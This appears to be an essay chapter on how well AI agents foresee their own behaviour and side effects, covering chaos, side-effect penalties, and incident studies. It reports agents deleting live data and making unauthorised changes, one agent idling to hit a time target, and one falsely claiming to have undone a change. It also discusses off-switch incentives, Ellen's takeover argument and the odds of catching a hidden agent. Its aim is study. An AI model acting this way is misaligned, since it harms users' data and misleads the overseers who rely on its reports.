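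In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents to estimate how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them doing the tasks. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were too long, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

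Yet when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 4% for Fable. An agent that can look at a clock and adjust can make a prediction about itself come true, even if it could not have predicted the result without the clock. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers examined, Astra appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up.

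Training can improve self-prediction within limits. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for giving accurate odds of success at each step of a task. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

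Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found what they call a fixed-point problem. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. Developers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but the next round might change it too, and nothing guarantees that the predictions would ever match the behaviour.

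## Foreseeing side effects in the world

Even an agent that knew exactly what it would do next could be badly wrong about the consequences. The office agent might be certain that it will delete some old files at noon but not know that the design team still uses them. An action's consequences depend mostly on the rest of the world, parts of which nobody can forecast for long.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

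Small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, which makes the weather the standard example of chaos. Without its constant, Ganguly's formula for the prediction horizon is

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

with $\delta$ as the tolerance, $\varepsilon$ as the initial error and $\lambda$ as the rate of growth.

Suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperature to within 0.1°C and can tolerate an error of 3.2°C can forecast ten days ahead, because the error reaches that limit after five doublings. Measurements a thousand times better allow about ten more doublings, which adds only 20 days, and measurements a million times better add about 40 days. Forecasting a particular day's temperature a year ahead would require measurements roughly 10<sup>53</sup> times better.

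Quantum mechanics rules out improvement on that scale, because it limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how fast it is moving. In some systems, this uncertainty grows quickly. If each bounce of a pinball multiplied the error in its position by ten, an error as wide as an atom would reach a centimetre after eight bounces.

Some people conclude that a superintelligence would be far from omniscient, because approximate knowledge of a chaotic system soon becomes useless for detailed forecasts. Laplace's imagined intelligence avoided this problem by knowing the present exactly. On this view, more intelligence would bring diminishing returns. Averages are often easier to forecast, so we know that next July will probably be warmer than next January, but in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

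The same people suggest that chaos might make humans harder to manipulate. Single neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances, so small uncertainties in the brain might grow until they affect what a person does. This is much more speculative, since it is unclear how far such effects reach. Con artists also manipulate people successfully without predicting the activity of individual neurons.

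### Steering without a forecast

An agent can often reach its goal without a forecast. Roofs protect people from rain they didn't predict, and a good pinball player who can't predict the tenth bounce can still keep the ball within reach of the flippers. An agent can similarly choose situations it understands, leave a margin for error, and correct its course as it goes. If errors double every two days, an agent that measures and corrects them daily lets them grow by only about 41% between corrections.

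Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a small push eventually has a large effect. But the agent has to know the system well enough to choose the right push, and has to keep measuring and pushing. If it can no longer do this, its control lasts only about as long as its forecast stays accurate.

This reply is convincing about the agent's goals but helps less with side effects. An agent can correct only what it measures, and it may have no reason to measure something it isn't aiming at. The pinball player watches the ball closely and may never notice that the noise is keeping the neighbours awake.

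### Processes without shortcuts and people who react

Other processes are hard to forecast even if we know the starting state exactly. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result much faster than by running it step by step.

Wolfram's examples were rows of black and white cells that follow a simple rule. Under one rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise turns white. If we start with a single black cell, we can work out a later row without computing every row before it. For example, after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the starting cell. Under another rule, a cell turns white if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it and its right-hand neighbour were white, and otherwise turns black. This rule looks no more complicated, but Matthew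 Cook proved that it can simulate any computer, so no shortcut can answer every question about its long-term behaviour.

Wolfram thought that irreducibility was common in nature. Nobody has shown how common it is in the matters people care about, and we can often predict a useful fact about a process without predicting every detail. Where there is no shortcut, an agent can still test actions on a copy of the system. This works well for software, but there is no copy of an economy to test on.

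People cause a further problem because they respond to what an agent does and to what it predicts. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, which helped prevent it from coming true. Merton called this a self-defeating prediction and listed it among five causes of unanticipated consequences.

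| Merton's cause | Example with the office agent |
| --- | --- |
| Ignorance | It deletes files that the design team needs, and nothing it has read mentions them |
| Error | It assumes that a clean-up that was harmless last month will be harmless again |
| Immediate interest | It checks only whether deleting the files will get the invoices done sooner |
| Basic values | It deletes everything older than 90 days because it treats the rule as binding, whatever follows |
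| Self-defeating prediction | It announces that the computers will be free at noon, so everyone starts a job at noon |

Chaos and irreducibility produce ignorance that research cannot remove. People's reactions can also be impossible to forecast, although an agent can sometimes find a forecast that remains true after people have read it, as with the fixed points of self-prediction. But when a side effect comes from error, immediate interest or basic values, the agent could have foreseen it if it had looked.

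### Penalties for side effects

Because developers would struggle to list everything an agent should leave alone, some researchers have tried to penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase in its way with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. A moderate penalty should make the agent walk round the vase and still let it make the omelette.

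Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world, compared with a baseline. Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states. With all three whole, the agent could reach any of the eight. If it breaks one, four states are permanently out of reach, and the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent could restore the original state gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so after breaking the first vase the agent has no reason to be careful with the rest.

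Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some extra goals that it does not pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

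Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i$ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on extra goal $i$ after that action, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the office agent needs disk space to finish the invoices. It can delete the design team's videos, for a reward of 1, or compress them, which is slower, for a reward of 0.9. The three extra goals are to edit a video, email a client and print a report. If the agent did nothing, it could score 10, 8 and 6 on them.

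| Action | Scores on the extra goals | Penalty before multiplying by λ | Final reward at λ = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the videos | 0, 8, 6 | 10/24 | 0.72 |
| Compress the videos | 9, 8, 6 | 1/24 | 0.87 |

The agent compresses the videos. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.27, it would delete them.

The extra goals don't need to resemble what people care about. In one of Turner and colleagues' small test grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Random goals can work because an action that destroys options or gains power affects the agent's prospects for many goals at once. Instrumental convergence rests on similar reasoning. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch.

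What counts as a side effect depends on what the agent compares the results of its actions with. If it uses the starting state, which seems a natural choice, it has a reason to prevent changes that were going to happen anyway. In one test, such an agent would take a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted can instead give it a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

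Both papers therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, but this comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an extra goal gives it a reward of 1 for every step it keeps running. With a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 under the extra goal. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is based on this difference of only 1, even though an agent that stayed passive afterward would keep running in the first case and be shut down in the second.

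The remedy is to forecast several steps ahead, assuming that the agent does nothing further, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues gave one agent a perfect model of its world, and by looking nine steps ahead in this way it passed all five of their tests, including the off-switch test. The version without such a model failed that one.

Outside a grid world, the agent has to forecast both what its action will cause and what would have happened otherwise. Beyond the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, the two forecasts may look the same on average, so the penalty for a later effect is close to zero, however large the effect. If there is no shortcut for predicting a process, the agent has to simulate every step of it for each forecast. It also has to guess how people would have reacted if it had done nothing, since doing nothing can cause harm too, such as when a colleague is waiting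 for invoices.

Later methods have kept the comparison with inaction. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent makes this comparison by imagining the results of each action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that attainable utility preservation gives designers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their method raises $\lambda$ after each harm and lowers it when things go well, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. This is a form of steering, so it works only for harms that somebody notices and records.

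### Damage by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Much of the damage researchers have measured has simpler causes than chaos. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, and in about half of these cases people outside the organisation could see the change. The rate of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

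Agents breached their permissions most often when requests were unclear. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two with that subject. The instructions told agents to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of runs they went ahead without asking. On the other tasks the rate was 8.4%. The test counted breaches whether or not they caused harm, so an agent that forwarded the right email by chance was still counted.

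In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading coding agents actually caused damage. One task was to write a script that added the contents of one file to another and could be run repeatedly without duplicating the text. The agent met this condition by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the particular harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which other agents had already caused harm, so the results don't estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. They do show that stronger models repeated many of the weaker models' mistakes.

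Telling an agent what it may touch can keep it from going beyond its task. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on matched tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It never went beyond its task with the statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. This suggests that the agent could avoid the damage but often failed to work out where its task ended. In Merton's terms, that failure looks more like immediate interest or curable ignorance than a limit on what anyone could foresee.

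Evidence also comes from real use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved lost data. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In July 2025, for instance, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

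Neither collection can give a failure rate, because people rarely file a report when an agent does its job. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to one by examining 20,574 real sessions for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done. These problems became less common overall, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking rules or reporting their own work inaccurately. Developers can object only to what they notice, so this method probably misses the damage that is hardest to see.

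### Ellen's argument about self-sufficient machines

The AI safety researcher Remmelt Ellen argues that the problem would become unsolvable if AI could maintain itself without people. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen considers machines that learn, make their own replacement parts, and run the mines and factories that supply them. Ellen expects such machines to eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if their makers had given them good goals.

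Ellen calls the process substrate-needs convergence. Instrumental convergence concerns what a system plans, whereas this argument is about natural selection among the system's parts. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the argument by another writer, sets it out in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. No system can fully model its environment, so machines that repair, upgrade or copy themselves will have effects they did not foresee.
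2. Some of their parts will come to act in ways that favour their own growth, and selection will make such parts more common.
3. Preventing this takes more control than any system could have.
4. Machines and living things need different conditions, and machines would win the competition.
5. The machines will therefore change the Earth until nothing living can survive.

To illustrate the difference in needs, Ellen notes that making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C. Ellen's mentor, Forrest Landry, estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years.

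Chaos and irreducibility support the first step. The third step is the crucial one, as Ellen agrees, but the summary omits its proof and offers a comparison instead. We can predict the pressure of a gas because the chaotic movements of its atoms average out, but we can't predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another, because small errors grow. The argument works only if the machines' effects on the world are like the three bodies in the ways that matter to life, and remain so despite constant correction.

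One reader objected that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups so that small errors cancel out. Another suggested that many copies of an AI could check one another's software and shut down any that had changed, which would remove the variation that selection needs. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two or more were corrupted in the same interval would be about three in a million.

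Ellen replies that such checks work well for single bits of data but not for larger questions, such as whether a whole network of factories is having safe effects. The checks would also remove the harmful variants they could detect and leave the others to spread. Perfect copies of a program can do unforeseen damage, and a machine that keeps learning will vary even if its stored files never decay. These points show that control would be incomplete, but not that the remaining errors must add up to disaster. The summary compares the growth-seeking parts to cancer. Whales have roughly a thousand times as many cells as people but don't seem to get more cancer, so controls can sometimes remain effective as size increases.

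Other readers suggested that a well-meaning AI that accepted the argument could shut itself down, or keep its factories on uninhabited planets. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen answers that deciding where to build is a matter of planning, while the danger comes from effects that nobody is tracking. Ellen also thinks it begs the question to assume that the AI would stay well-meaning for long enough. That is a fair answer to the suggestion about shutting down, but it is less persuasive about the factories, because a factory on another planet has far fewer ways to harm life on Earth, whether or not anyone is tracking its effects.

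Ellen is right that good intentions don't guarantee acceptable side effects, as the incidents with coding agents show on a small scale. But the claim that control must fail is unproven. A thermostat keeps a room within safe limits without forecasting the weather. Whether something similar could work for a planet full of factories depends on how quickly the harm would build up and whether anything was measuring it.

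### Exposure by accident

An agent trying to stay hidden has the same trouble foreseeing side effects as one trying to be careful. Something it never considered could give it away, as when traffic from OpenAI's agents brought down their own message board in July 2026. An agent trained to avoid side effects might be harder to notice because it would disturb less, although a penalty like Turner and colleagues' would also discourage it from gaining power.

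The traces an AI leaves by accident are noticed only if someone looks at them. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small database on Microsoft's cloud service. Without warning, the agent chose an expensive version at $375 a month and created other services that weren't needed. The agent wasn't hiding anything, but the charges accumulated for six months before the developer found out from a bill for $2,400, for something that should have cost about $30.

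In another case, an agent changed a configuration file against instructions and then falsely told the developer that it had undone the change. Observers who rely on the agent's account will miss such changes whether or not the agent means to deceive them.

As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 5% chance of leaving a trace it did not foresee. If people correctly interpret and act on one such trace in ten, and the chances are independent, they have about a 39% chance of catching the agent. If they do so for only one trace in a hundred, the chance falls to about 5%, even though the agent is just as likely to leave traces.
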